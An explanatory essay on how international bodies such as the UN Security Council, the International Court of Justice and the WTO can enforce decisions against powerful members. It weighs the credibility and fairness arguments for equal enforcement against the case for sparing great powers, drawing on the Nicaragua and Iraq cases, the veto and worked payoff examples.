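# Enforcing an International Body's Decisions Against Its Powerful Members

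## What an international body can do when a member defies it

International bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization make decisions that their member states have promised to follow, but very few have their own police or troops. When a member refuses to comply, the body has to get the other members to act, which is much harder if the member pays a fifth of the budget or can veto the penalty. The body may lose everyone else's respect if it lets the refusal pass, but if it punishes the member, that member may withhold money, stop cooperating or leave.

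In 1986 the United States defied the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial organ, which hears disputes between states. The United States had armed the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. On 27 June the Court held in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) that these acts broke international law and that the United States owed reparations. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, arguing that the Court had no jurisdiction. Nicaragua's supporters then took the judgment to the UN Security Council in a draft resolution that the research group Security Council Report lists as *S/18428*. The United States vetoed the draft, which called for full and immediate compliance, and Nicaragua never received compensation.

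The other members could do nothing more and let small states conclude that a judgment binds only countries without a veto. Or they could look for another way to enforce the judgment against the United States, which had already withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and might withdraw from other commitments. In practice, the General Assembly passed resolutions urging compliance, and the matter went no further.

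The case was hard because the United States was a powerful member, meaning a state whose veto, money, market, arms or technology a body cannot easily do without. A body therefore has to care about its standing with such a state, which is the state's willingness to remain a member, pay, give access and take its decisions seriously.

### The decisions a member can defy

The seriousness of a refusal depends on what the body decided. Most of what the General Assembly produces is advice. All 193 UN members sit in it with one vote each, and Articles 10 to 12 of the United Nations Charter allow them to discuss almost anything and make recommendations, but not to make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks. A state that ignores a recommendation breaks no legal duty. The US embargo on Cuba remains in place even though, as a left-wing lawyers' association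 complains in Common Dreams' *International Lawyers Decry US Aggression Against Cuba, Urge Solidarity With Its People*, the Assembly has called for its end for more than three decades, with the United States and Israel consistently opposed.

The General Assembly cannot order the United States to trade with Cuba, but it can require it to pay a share of the UN's expenses. Under Article 17, the Assembly approves the UN budget and divides the expenses among the members, who must then pay. In *US may lose its voting right in United Nations*, Stéphane Dujarric, the Secretary-General's spokesman, called these payments, including those for the peacekeeping budget, "a legal obligation under the UN Charter".

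The UN Security Council has the widest power to bind states. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Its strongest decisions come under Chapter VII. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order either measures short of force (Article 41) or military action (Article 42). Article 39 also allows the Council to recommend measures without ordering them. Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the Council in January 2026 that no other body can legally require every state to comply with its decisions on peace and security, according to the United Nations' *'Law of the Jungle' Replacing Rules-Based Order, Secretary-General Warns*.

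A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the states in the case. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If one side fails to carry out a judgment, the other may turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or order measures to enforce it. A judgment can be hard to obtain, because every UN member belongs to the Court but not all accept its jurisdiction automatically. The Court also issues interim orders while a case is running. Russia has kept attacking Ukraine in violation of one, as the Associated Press noted in *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether a state can use Article 94 to take a breach of an interim order to the Council, since the text refers to a "judgment".

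Technical agencies mostly produce findings. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors report to the Director General, and its Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to the agency's members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. This process is verification, the inspection and monitoring that show whether a state is keeping a rule, and imposing a penalty requires a further decision, often by another body.

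### The tools, from mildest to harshest

Enforcement is any penalty that a body, or other members acting on its decision, imposes on a member for breaking a rule or ignoring a decision. The main tools are listed below, with the Charter article where there is one.

| Tool | Who decides | Who carries it out | Can a permanent member veto it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A court, an assembly or an inspectorate | The same body, then governments and the press | Only in the Security Council |
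| Loss of the Assembly vote (Article 19) | Nobody: it follows from two years' arrears, unless the Assembly excuses the member | The Assembly | No |
| Suspension from membership rights (Article 5) | The Assembly by two thirds, on the Council's recommendation | UN organs | Yes |
| Expulsion (Article 6) | The Assembly by two thirds, on the Council's recommendation | UN organs | Yes |
| Withdrawn benefits, such as technical aid | The agency's governing board | The agency's staff | Usually not |
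| Trade retaliation | World Trade Organization members, after a ruling | The state that won the case | No |
| Sanctions (Article 41) | The Security Council | All members, or those the Council picks | Yes |
| Force (Article 42) | The Security Council | Members that supply troops | Yes |

The order is rough. A state that lives on exports would probably take suspension from the UN over the loss of its largest market.

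Article 19 is nearly automatic, whereas action under Articles 5, 6, 41 and 42 is optional because they use the word "may". Under Article 19, a member whose arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years "shall have no vote" in the Assembly. The only exception in the text is if the Assembly accepts that the member could not help failing to pay. Suspension under Article 5 also requires the Council to have already taken preventive or enforcement action against the member, and expulsion under Article 6 is for a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles. The UN has never suspended or expelled a member under these two articles. It came closest to an expulsion in 1974, when a majority of the Council supported expelling South Africa. France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed the proposal, which shows that permanent members can use the veto to protect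 friendly states as well as themselves.

When the Council orders sanctions, customs officers and bank regulators in the member states apply them. Under Article 48, the Council may assign the job to all members or only some. A country that loses trade because of sanctions on its neighbour has a right under Article 50 to consult the Council about its difficulties, but no right to compensation. For military action, Article 43 commits members to sign agreements making forces available to the Council. No member has ever signed one, so the Council can only authorise willing governments to fight.

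The World Trade Organization relies even more on the injured party for enforcement. If a state loses a case and keeps the offending measure, the members authorise the winner to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The organisation itself collects nothing. A losing state can also hold up a ruling by appealing it, because the appeals body has no members to hear the case. It lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments.

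Governments sometimes punish a state on their own initiative. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice found Myanmar responsible for genocide against its Rohingya minority. The United Kingdom then sanctioned five senior Myanmar officers, announced curbs on aviation fuel and expelled the country's defence attaché (Head Topics, *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing says junta will not fully comply*). This is a borderline case of enforcement, because the judgment gave Britain a reason to act but the Court had no power to order these measures.

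### What gives a member power over the body

The veto is a powerful member's clearest protection against enforcement. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. The great powers demanded this privilege as a condition of joining. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

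A large budget share gives a member power more slowly than a veto does, but it also works in bodies that have no veto. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States owes 22% and China 20%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. By 30 September 2026, American arrears had reached $4.26 billion, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Part of the peacekeeping debt comes from a law Congress passed in 1994, which caps American payments at 25% of peacekeeping costs. The UN charges the United States 26.15%, so the debt can grow even in a year when the government pays all that the cap allows.

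The United States has used the money it owes to bargain. In April 2026 it told the UN that it would not pay unless the organisation cut costs and reduced China's influence, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"*. The title quotes Raphaël Viana David of the International Service for Human Rights, who means that the largest payers expect to see their priorities reflected across the organisation. He also found cases of China and Russia blocking or cutting funds for UN human rights investigations. In September the United States paid $725 million, leaving $1.312 billion owed to the regular budget. UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN* presents this as a payment to keep its Assembly vote, but UN reform may also have been a motive. A US official had said that any payment would depend on continued reform, and the UN had by then cut its budget by 9%. Human Rights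 Watch, in *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026), blamed late payments by both China and the United States for cuts to human rights work, and urged members to "explore new avenues" for holding non-payers to account.

Market size matters most when the penalty is retaliation. A tariff hurts the country that imposes it as well as the exporter, and a small economy buys too little to hurt a large one. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 an arbitrator allowed it to withhold up to $21 million a year in trade benefits, too little for any large American exporter to notice. Retaliation by the United States against Antigua under the same procedure could ruin Antigua's government.

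The last source of a member's power is control of the thing the body regulates. Nuclear inspectors depend on governments to let them into sites, and a state that holds the material, laboratories and engineers can refuse. The proposed international AI agency, a body of states, would set standards for the most capable AI systems and check compliance. It would depend in the same way on the countries where companies build those systems.

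A state can have one of these kinds of power without the others. Japan owes 6.9% of the UN's regular budget, the third-largest share Legis1 lists, but has no veto. Russia has a veto and pays far less. A state without any of these kinds of power can also be hard to punish if powerful states protect it. Myanmar has no veto, no large share of the budget, and no market that others fear to lose, but China and Russia have close relations with its government and could block Council action on its behalf.

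### Credibility, legitimacy and effectiveness

A body has credibility when its members expect it to respond to a violation as its rules provide. Legitimacy is the belief that the body has the right to be obeyed, whether or not it can punish. A body is effective if states behave differently because of what it does. The Myanmar case shows why these three should be kept separate, though people often call them all "respect".

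On 19 November 2026, the Court held a state responsible for genocide for the first time. It found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya in 2017, and it ordered the government to allow a safe and voluntary return (Los Angeles Times, *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide*, 2026). Many people treated the ruling as authoritative. France called the Court's rulings final and binding and said it would seek a Council meeting (The Times of Israel, *France calls for UN Security Council action*, 2026). Even the Rohingya militants whose attacks had set off the crackdown asked the UN to see that Myanmar complied. Myanmar's spokeswoman called the decision unfair and pointed to the nine-to-six vote. A week later, President Min Aung Hlaing, who had commanded the army in 2017, said his government would not comply with parts of the ruling (Outlook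 India, *'Inappropriate' ICJ Orders?*, 2026).

So the Court had a good deal of legitimacy, at least outside Myanmar, but little prospect of being effective. Its credibility is harder to judge. The Court did everything its rules require when it heard the case and ruled. The Council is free to decide whether to act on the judgment, so it would break no rule by doing nothing. By the strict definition, neither body's credibility would then suffer, though the refugees in Bangladesh and many small governments would probably disagree.

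A body can also have high legitimacy with most members but low legitimacy with the few that matter most. On the day of the judgment, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed that state consent is "of paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The International Criminal Court tries individuals and is separate from the court that ruled on Myanmar. The wording does not make clear whether the leaders meant to include the court that ruled on Myanmar, but three of the five states that could enforce its judgments signed the declaration.

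Even a credible penalty can fail to make a member comply. Venezuela fell far enough behind on its dues to lose its vote in the UN General Assembly, as Article 19 of the UN Charter requires, and in January 2026 it still owed $38 million.

Letting a breach pass probably damages a body's credibility more when the body could have punished it. In 1964 the General Assembly could have taken away the Soviet Union's vote under Article 19 but declined to, which showed members that it would spare some offenders. The International Court of Justice cannot enforce its rulings, because it has no police and no budget to withhold. Every government knew this before joining, so members learn little when the Court does nothing about a breach.

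The Security Council can do more on paper than any other body, but a single veto can leave it as helpless as the Court against a permanent member or its friends. The veto in the Nicaragua case was on the record, so everyone could see who had stopped the Council and why. Often there is no such record, because governments do not put forward drafts they expect to fail. The Council was due to discuss Myanmar in private on 7 December 2026, at Britain's request. If no draft comes to a vote, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the Council's members were blocked or unwilling to act.

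## The case for enforcing rules equally against powerful members

The usual argument for punishing a powerful member is that sparing it would lead some other members to break rules they would otherwise have kept. Governments keep burdensome promises partly because they expect a penalty for breaking them, and they judge how a body will react to a breach by how it reacted before. The cases they remember best involve powerful members. Newspapers report American arrears to the UN, while a small country can fall behind for years without anyone abroad noticing. If the body spares a powerful member, other governments conclude that a breach is less risky than they had thought.

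The argument concerns rules that a government would break if it could do so with little consequence, so it holds even if fear of a penalty doesn't explain all obedience. Many international rules suit the states that agreed to them, and governments deliver foreign mail, for example, without being threatened. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom supported the argument by reasoning that penalties matter more as agreements demand more of their members. People usually support the claim that governments learn from past cases by citing the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which failed to stop Italy from conquering Abyssinia in the 1930s.

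### A worked example

Suppose a state would gain 10 units from breaking a rule, whether or not it was punished, and would lose 30 if other members punished it. If it estimates the chance of punishment as *p*, its expected gain from breaking the rule is 10 − 30*p*. This is negative when *p* is above one third, so the state obeys only if it thinks punishment is at least that likely.

Suppose a state starts with an estimate of 0.5 and obeys. Then a great power breaks the same rule and the body does nothing. The state's next action depends on how it interprets the event.

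| What the state believes | Chance of punishment | Expected result of a breach | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the great power's breach | 0.5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Obeys |
| The body would treat it much as it treated the great power | 0.2 | 10 − 6 = +4 | Breaks the rule |
| Great powers are a separate class | 0.5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Obeys |

The argument therefore depends on governments taking a great power's case as evidence about their own, and many are probably unsure whether it is. If the state thinks there is a chance *w* that the body would be as lenient with it as with the great power, its estimate becomes 0.5 − 0.3*w*, which falls below one third only when *w* is more than about 56%.

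Even if the chance of punishment fell from 0.5 to 0.2 for every state, only some would change their behaviour. With a penalty of 30, states that stand to gain less than 6 would still obey, and those that stand to gain more than 15 were already breaking the rule. The harm the body does by sparing a great power depends on how many states stand to gain between 6 and 15, and they are hard to count.

The credibility argument is probably weaker for small states than its supporters suggest, and stronger for other great powers and the states they protect. A small state without powerful friends has good reason to think that great powers are a separate class. It already knows who has a veto, so it learns very little from seeing another one used. Russia or China can learn something more useful from a decision to spare the United States, and so can a government like Myanmar's, which may hope that a permanent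 member will protect it. The argument also has more force when a rule, like Article 19, makes no distinction between members, because when a great power escapes the penalty, the others learn something they could not have read in the Charter.

A body could try to make up for its leniency by raising the penalty for everyone else. At a 0.2 chance of punishment, a penalty above 50 would deter the state again. But weak members would face a harsher penalty for a breach that strong members commit unpunished, and many members would object even if it worked.

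### Treating like cases alike

That objection is about fairness, and its best-known statement is in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, by the New York University law professor Thomas Franck. Franck defines legitimacy as the quality that leads people to think a rule fair because it was made and is applied by "right process". People who believe this tend to comply voluntarily. He cites Tom Tyler's research on why Americans obey the law, which concluded that people who accept an authority's right to direct them feel bound to obey whether or not they risk punishment. Franck argues that international law needs this feeling more than national law does because it has so few ways to compel anyone.

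In Franck's account, a rule looks more legitimate if its wording is clear, it carries the symbols of authority and it belongs to a larger system of rules about how to make rules. It must also be coherent, which means that it treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules. Franck takes an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Even if Dworkin thought it wrong to hold manufacturers liable for accidents that were not their fault, he would prefer a law that did so for the makers of both washing machines and cars, or for neither, to a law that did so for only one of them.

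Dworkin's ranking creates a problem for anyone who argues from both fairness and credibility. A body that cannot punish the United States could treat like cases alike by punishing nobody. That would be fair, but no member would then see any risk of punishment.

Franck allows exceptions to equal treatment if they rest on a general principle. Under the 1947 trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a government that gives one member a trade benefit must give it to all, yet rich countries may give the poorest ones better access to their markets. Franck finds this coherent because it serves the agreement's purpose of increasing trade for everyone, and because other rules, including the scale of UN dues, make similar allowances for poverty. He contrasts it with an imaginary scheme that forgives the debts of countries whose names begin with the letters A to M.

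An exemption for great powers has to pass the same test. Its defenders can appeal to the principle that the UN could not keep the peace without its strongest members. They can also argue that every member consented to the veto when it joined, and Franck treats consent as the traditional condition for a legitimate rule. But Franck also counts the equality of states among the basic rules of the international system, and Article 2 of the Charter affirms it. An unwritten exemption is much harder to defend than the veto, because the members agreed to a text that does not contain it.

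Franck thought that legitimacy affects powerful members too, and cited the Nicaragua case as an example. When the United States accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, it excluded domestic matters and reserved the right to decide which matters were domestic. American lawyers could have ended the case by invoking this clause, but they never did. Franck's explanation was that no lawyer wanted to tell the judges that an attack on Nicaraguan harbours was a domestic affair. The example gives him only limited support, because the same government later ignored the judgment.

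The fairness argument can hold even when the credibility argument fails. Suppose the state in the worked example values keeping a rule it considers fair at 6. A breach would then bring it only 4, and it would obey at any chance of punishment above about 13%. If it stops believing in the rule after seeing a great power go unpunished, the threshold returns to one third. A state that had always put its own risk of punishment at 25% would now break the rule, even though its estimate has not changed. It always knew that great powers were treated differently, but it is no longer as willing to accept that.

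### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The best-known appeal to a body's credibility concerned Iraq, which was not a powerful member. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq obstructed the inspectors sent to check, and by the time of the appeal none had worked there since December 1998.

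President George W. Bush, in his *Address to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (12 September 2002), treated this record as a test of the UN. He said the founders had created the Security Council so that its resolutions, unlike those of the League, "would be more than wishes". By his count, the Council had renewed its demands for Iraqi cooperation twelve times between 1991 and 1999. He asked whether its resolutions were to be "honored and enforced or cast aside without consequence", and whether the UN would become irrelevant. He promised to work with the Council on new resolutions, but said that if the existing ones went unenforced, "action will be unavoidable".

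Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, shared part of this view. He told the Assembly that the Council needed the political will to act even in the most difficult cases, UN News reported in *Annan stresses vital role of multilateral institutions in address to UN Assembly*. He also said that when states use force beyond self-defence, nothing can replace the "unique legitimacy" the UN provides. He treated the Council's credibility as a reason for the Council to act, but did not use it to justify others acting in its place.

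Four days after Bush's speech, Iraq announced that inspectors could return "without conditions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. The American government called this stalling. Still, Iraq made the offer after years of refusal, as one would expect if governments respond to the risk of punishment. But the threat came from the United States, and the Iraqi government may have learned little from it about what the Council would do.

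On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply", with 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes, and gave inspectors the right to enter any site, including the presidential palaces. If Iraq lied or obstructed them, the Council would meet immediately "to consider the situation". The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences". The American Society of International Law noted in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* that many people took this phrase to include armed force.

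The vote was unanimous partly because the text did not settle who would decide on war. France welcomed the removal of any "automaticity", meaning a right to attack as soon as Iraq committed another breach. UN News (2002) reported that Cameroon's ambassador was glad the sponsors had ruled out "hidden triggers". The American ambassador gave the same assurance in the *U.S. Explanation of Vote* and said that any further breach would come back to the Council, but added that the resolution did not stop any member from enforcing UN decisions itself if the Council failed to act decisively. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, stressed in his *Explanation of Vote* (2002) that Iraq had defied the United Nations and not any particular member state. On his account the UN was the injured party, so one might expect it to choose the remedy.

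The Security Council did not get to choose whether to back the invasion of Iraq. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) gives the findings of the British inquiry into the war, which Chilcot chaired. The inquiry found that Bush decided in December 2002 that inspections would not achieve what he wanted and that the United States would take military action early in 2003. At the end of January the British prime minister, Tony Blair, accepted that timetable, and Bush agreed to help him by seeking a further resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. By 12 March it was clear that the two governments could not win a majority for the resolution before the attack. They withdrew the draft without a vote on 17 March, as Democracy Now! reported in *President Bush Vows to Attack Iraq* (2003), and the invasion began within days.

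In those last weeks, both governments relied heavily on the credibility argument. The White House (2003) called for a Security Council "whose words have meaning" and named Bosnia, Kosovo and Rwanda as places where the UN had failed to act. British ministers told Parliament that relying on more inspections would "emasculate the authority of the United Nations", according to Hansard (2003), the official record of its debates. Blair made the claim about learning, warning in a speech covered in DW's *Blair Fights for Political Life in House Vote* that pulling back would send a dangerous message to other "tyrants".

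### Defending the Council by going around it

The obvious objection is that the United States and Britain, both permanent members, cited the Council's authority as a reason to bypass the Council. In Resolution 1441 the Council had said that it would receive reports and consider what to do, and after doing so most of its members wanted to give the inspectors more time. Chilcot concluded that by acting without that majority's support, Britain was in fact "undermining" the authority it claimed to be upholding. Other governments learned a good deal from the invasion about what the United States would do to a state it considered defiant, but they gained no reason to expect more from the Council.

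Bush, in his *Address to the Nation on Iraq* (2003), replied that the Council had already authorised force. Resolution 678 (1990) authorised members to use "all necessary means" to reverse the invasion of Kuwait and restore peace in the area, and Resolution 687 (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Bush argued that if Iraq broke those terms, members could use force again. He said that the issue was "a question of will", not of authority, and that because the Council had not met its responsibilities, "we will rise to ours".

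The text of Resolution 1441 gives this view some support. It recalls both earlier resolutions, and it requires the Council to consider a further breach but not to vote again. But Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, found the question hard. In mid-January he told Blair that a further resolution was necessary, by the end of February he thought that a "reasonable case" existed without one, and he finally advised that the "better view" was that none was needed. Chilcot's inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal. If Bush was right, the invasion enforced a decision that the Council had made twelve years earlier; otherwise the invaders were acting on their own decision, however sincerely they believed that they were helping the Council.

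Bush also complained that some permanent members had promised to veto any resolution that would compel Iraq to disarm. This answer is weaker because the sponsors had also failed to win a majority, so they could not say that one or two states were blocking what most of the Council's members wanted.

Iraq's weapons raise another difficulty for the credibility argument. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion, and its 2004 findings did not support ministers' earlier talk of "vast stocks". A penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid it by obeying. In the worked example, suppose the state believes it has a 0.5 chance of being punished if it breaks the rule and a 0.2 chance if it obeys. Obeying then reduces its expected loss by 9, less than the 10 it would gain from a breach, so it breaks the rule. Iraq had violated its obligations to the inspectors for years, but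 another government might reasonably have wondered whether full disarmament would have prevented the invasion.

None of this refutes the claim that unpunished defiance weakens obedience, but anyone who accepts that claim must also apply it to the United States and Britain. The United States had already defied the Nicaragua judgment, and in 2003 the two countries invaded Iraq without the Security Council majority they had sought, knowing they could veto any penalty. Governments may learn most from the most visible cases, and in this one they saw the Council's rules fail to restrain two of its permanent members.

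## The case for sparing the great powers to keep them inside

The Security Council could not have punished the United States and Britain for invading Iraq even if its thirteen other members had all wanted to. The governments that designed the UN intended this. They thought that a body that tried to coerce a great power might start a major war or break up, and that it would lose more from that power's absence than from letting it go unpunished.

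The UN's founders designed the veto with the League of Nations in mind. The United States never joined the League, which expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland. E-International Relations' *The Veto* describes the veto as a "carrot" to bring both countries into the United Nations. The veto was also narrower than the League's voting rule, which had let any member of the League's Council, large or small, block action.

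### The argument at San Francisco

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a formula for the veto at Yalta in February 1945. When governments met in San Francisco that spring to write the Charter, the smaller ones wanted to know how far the veto reached. Forde and Evatt (1945), who led Australia's delegation, told the acting prime minister, Ben Chifley, in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* that New Zealand had found the formula far from clear and had asked the conference's sponsors (the three Yalta powers and China) to explain which decisions a veto could stop. Only Britain replied, and its delegate, Alexander Cadogan, gave his personal opinion that a veto could not stop the Council from investigating a dispute.

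In their joint statement of 7 June, the sponsors took a harder line than Cadogan. They accepted that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute, but they wanted a veto over investigations, because an investigation could start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. Their main reason, quoted in Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), was that nobody could expect the permanent members to take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". They added that the smaller members had a kind of veto too. The Council then had eleven seats and needed seven votes, so any five of its six elected members could block a decision by voting together.

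Some delegates objected that the veto contradicted the equality of states, and that a fixed list of permanent members would go out of date. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. Australia still proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, so more than half of the delegations declined to support the great powers. As the veto's defenders point out, the smaller states did consent to it in the end, but many did so because the alternative was to have no organisation.

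It is hard to know whether the great powers would have stayed out without a veto. The South African judge Richard Goldstone thought there was "no question" they would have, but *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), which quotes him, disputes that the vetoes were unavoidable. At least part of the demand was negotiable. The Soviet Union had also wanted a veto over discussion, and Stalin dropped that demand on 6 June after an American envoy raised it with him in Moscow. He would probably not have given up the veto over sanctions and force, which the Americans wanted too.

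### Inis Claude's defence of the veto

The American political scientist Inis Claude gave the best-known defence of the veto in *Swords into Plowshares* (1956). Claude thought the veto was a symptom of the UN's failure to keep the peace, rather than the cause as critics claimed, because the UN could not coerce a great power under any voting rules. Without a veto, a majority could order action against the Soviet Union, and the members would then have to fight a world war or abandon their own decision. The veto blocks such action before it begins, and Claude preferred a deadlocked Council to either outcome.

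Sparing the great powers also benefits small states, because a binding decision against a great power would require them to join sanctions, and perhaps a war, that they might not survive. They can still choose to resist a great power, since Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies. Governments that have armed Ukraine since 2022 have not needed the Council's permission.

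Russia makes a similar argument today. Its deputy ambassador to the UN, Anna Evstigneeva, said in October 2026 that the veto was a guarantee against new global threats, not a defect (РАПСИ, *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон*, 2026). In April, Russia and China had vetoed a draft resolution on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, near Iran. Evstigneeva said the draft would have given "carte blanche" for further aggression (News, *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto*, 2026). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, accused the two countries of shielding Iran.

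Claude's argument is strongest when the proposed penalty is force against a state with nuclear weapons. It gives much less reason to spare a great power from publicity or the loss of its Assembly vote, since neither is likely to start a world war. The United States itself did not think every penalty needed a veto, and in 1946 it proposed removing the veto on punishing atomic violations. Anyone who wants to spare great powers from mild penalties has to argue that such penalties would make them leave or stop cooperating.

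### What a departure would cost

Suppose a member pays 22 of the 100 units in a body's yearly budget and would leave with probability *q* if the body punished it. Punishing the member would then cost the body an expected 22*q* units a year in dues. Enforcement would also benefit the remaining members, mostly by deterring other breaches. If that benefit is worth *G* units a year, enforcement loses more than it gains when *q* is above *G*/22.

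If the gain from punishing the member is 5.5 units, the body should spare it when the chance of exit is above 25%. If the gain is more than 22 units, the body should punish the member even if it is certain to leave.

But a great power also supplies things that are not in the budget, such as troops, intelligence and access to its territory. If these are worth *V* units a year, the threshold falls to *G*/(22 + *V*).

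| Yearly gain from enforcement | Threshold if only dues are lost | Threshold if *V* = 33 | Threshold if *V* = 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 11 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 22 | 100% | 40% | 20% |

The other members could replace American dues if they cared enough. The American share of the UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $759 million, which is small for a group of nearly 200 governments. But they could not replace American military power or require the United States to admit inspectors after it left. The case for sparing a great power therefore depends more on *V* than on its dues, and nobody has a good way to measure *V*.

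These thresholds also assume that the member would certainly stay and pay in full if spared. If it had a 10% chance of leaving anyway, the 25% threshold would rise to 35%, because punishment would cause only the added risk. If it would stay but pay only half its dues, the body would have less to lose, and the threshold would instead be 50%.

Other changes make enforcement look worse. If the member's exit destroyed the whole gain, perhaps because other governments decided the body was collapsing, the threshold would fall from 25% to 20%. If the penalty deterred others for one year but the member stayed away for ten, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. If the member withheld a tenth of its dues whenever it was punished but stayed, the threshold would be about 17%.

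The body has to guess *q*, and the member has a reason to exaggerate it. If a threat to leave is enough to avoid a penalty, powerful members will threaten to leave more often. How they behaved after past penalties is better evidence than their threats, though it may be weak evidence of how they would respond to a new kind of body or a harsher penalty.

### Friends of the great powers

Great powers often use the veto to protect other states, which weakens the claim that the veto exists to prevent wars between great powers. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes cast by permanent members on 264 drafts and amendments by the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them and the United States 94. The United States has most often used its veto to protect Israel. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, with China joining it on ten. Between 1974 and 1981 the United States,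 Britain and France together vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia, even though sanctions on South Africa were very unlikely to start a war with France.

Defenders can reply that punishing an ally may draw its protector into a conflict. Russia had forces in Syria, so an attack on the Syrian government could have become a fight with Russia. But that risk does not explain why Russia vetoed drafts in 2022 and 2023 that would have extended deliveries of aid such as food and medicine across the Syrian border, since nobody was proposing to fight Russia over them.

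Defenders can more fairly argue that powers shielding a government from the Council sometimes give way. Britain vetoed seven draft resolutions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in the 1960s and 1970s, yet the Council imposed sanctions there in 1966 and widened them in 1968. It also imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. Keeping these powers inside gave other members a chance to persuade them, although black South Africans had to wait until 1994 for the right to vote.

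### Whether an exemption weakens the rule

According to Global Issues' *'Big Five' Crushes 'Small Five' Over Veto Powers* (2012), the Peruvian diplomat Víctor Andrés Belaúnde complained that when a great power and a small one are in conflict at the UN, "the small power disappears". Franck's fairness argument supports this complaint, since other states may stop feeling bound by a rule that the strong can ignore.

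Supporters of the veto answer that a great power is still bound by the rules even when its veto protects it from punishment. Russia broke the Charter when it invaded Ukraine, even though it could veto any Council action in response. Supporters also say that abolishing the veto would not give small states equal enforcement, because the great powers would leave and the remaining members would find it harder to protect small states even from each other. In 1990 the Council could authorise force to free Kuwait because no permanent member vetoed it.

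This is a good answer to the objection that the exemption is unfair in itself, but the permanent members have stretched it beyond its terms. A party to a dispute is supposed to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, and Council members did so eight times between 1946 and 1951. Security Council Report cites a scholar who found 16 failures to comply from 1952 to 1990, and says compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. In 2014 Russia vetoed a draft declaring its planned referendum in Crimea invalid, and no Council member raised the abstention rule when explaining its vote. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own right to vote in similar cases.

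Russia could contest whether the rule applied, because the Charter does not define a "dispute" and the Council often leaves unclear whether a draft resolution concerns peaceful settlement or enforcement. Still, small states agreed in 1945 to a veto with this limit, and the great powers have mostly ignored the limit. The Interpreter's *Actually, the UN is broken* accepts that the veto was never a design flaw but calls it "a mechanism of impunity" when permanent members use it to shield their own breaches of the Charter.

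Several governments circulated a draft Assembly resolution encouraging members to respect the abstention rule, but they had not put it to a vote by the end of the 80th session in September 2026 (Gaston, 2026, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*). Restoring the rule would answer some of the objections without asking the great powers to accept punishment by a majority.

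### Raising the political cost of a veto

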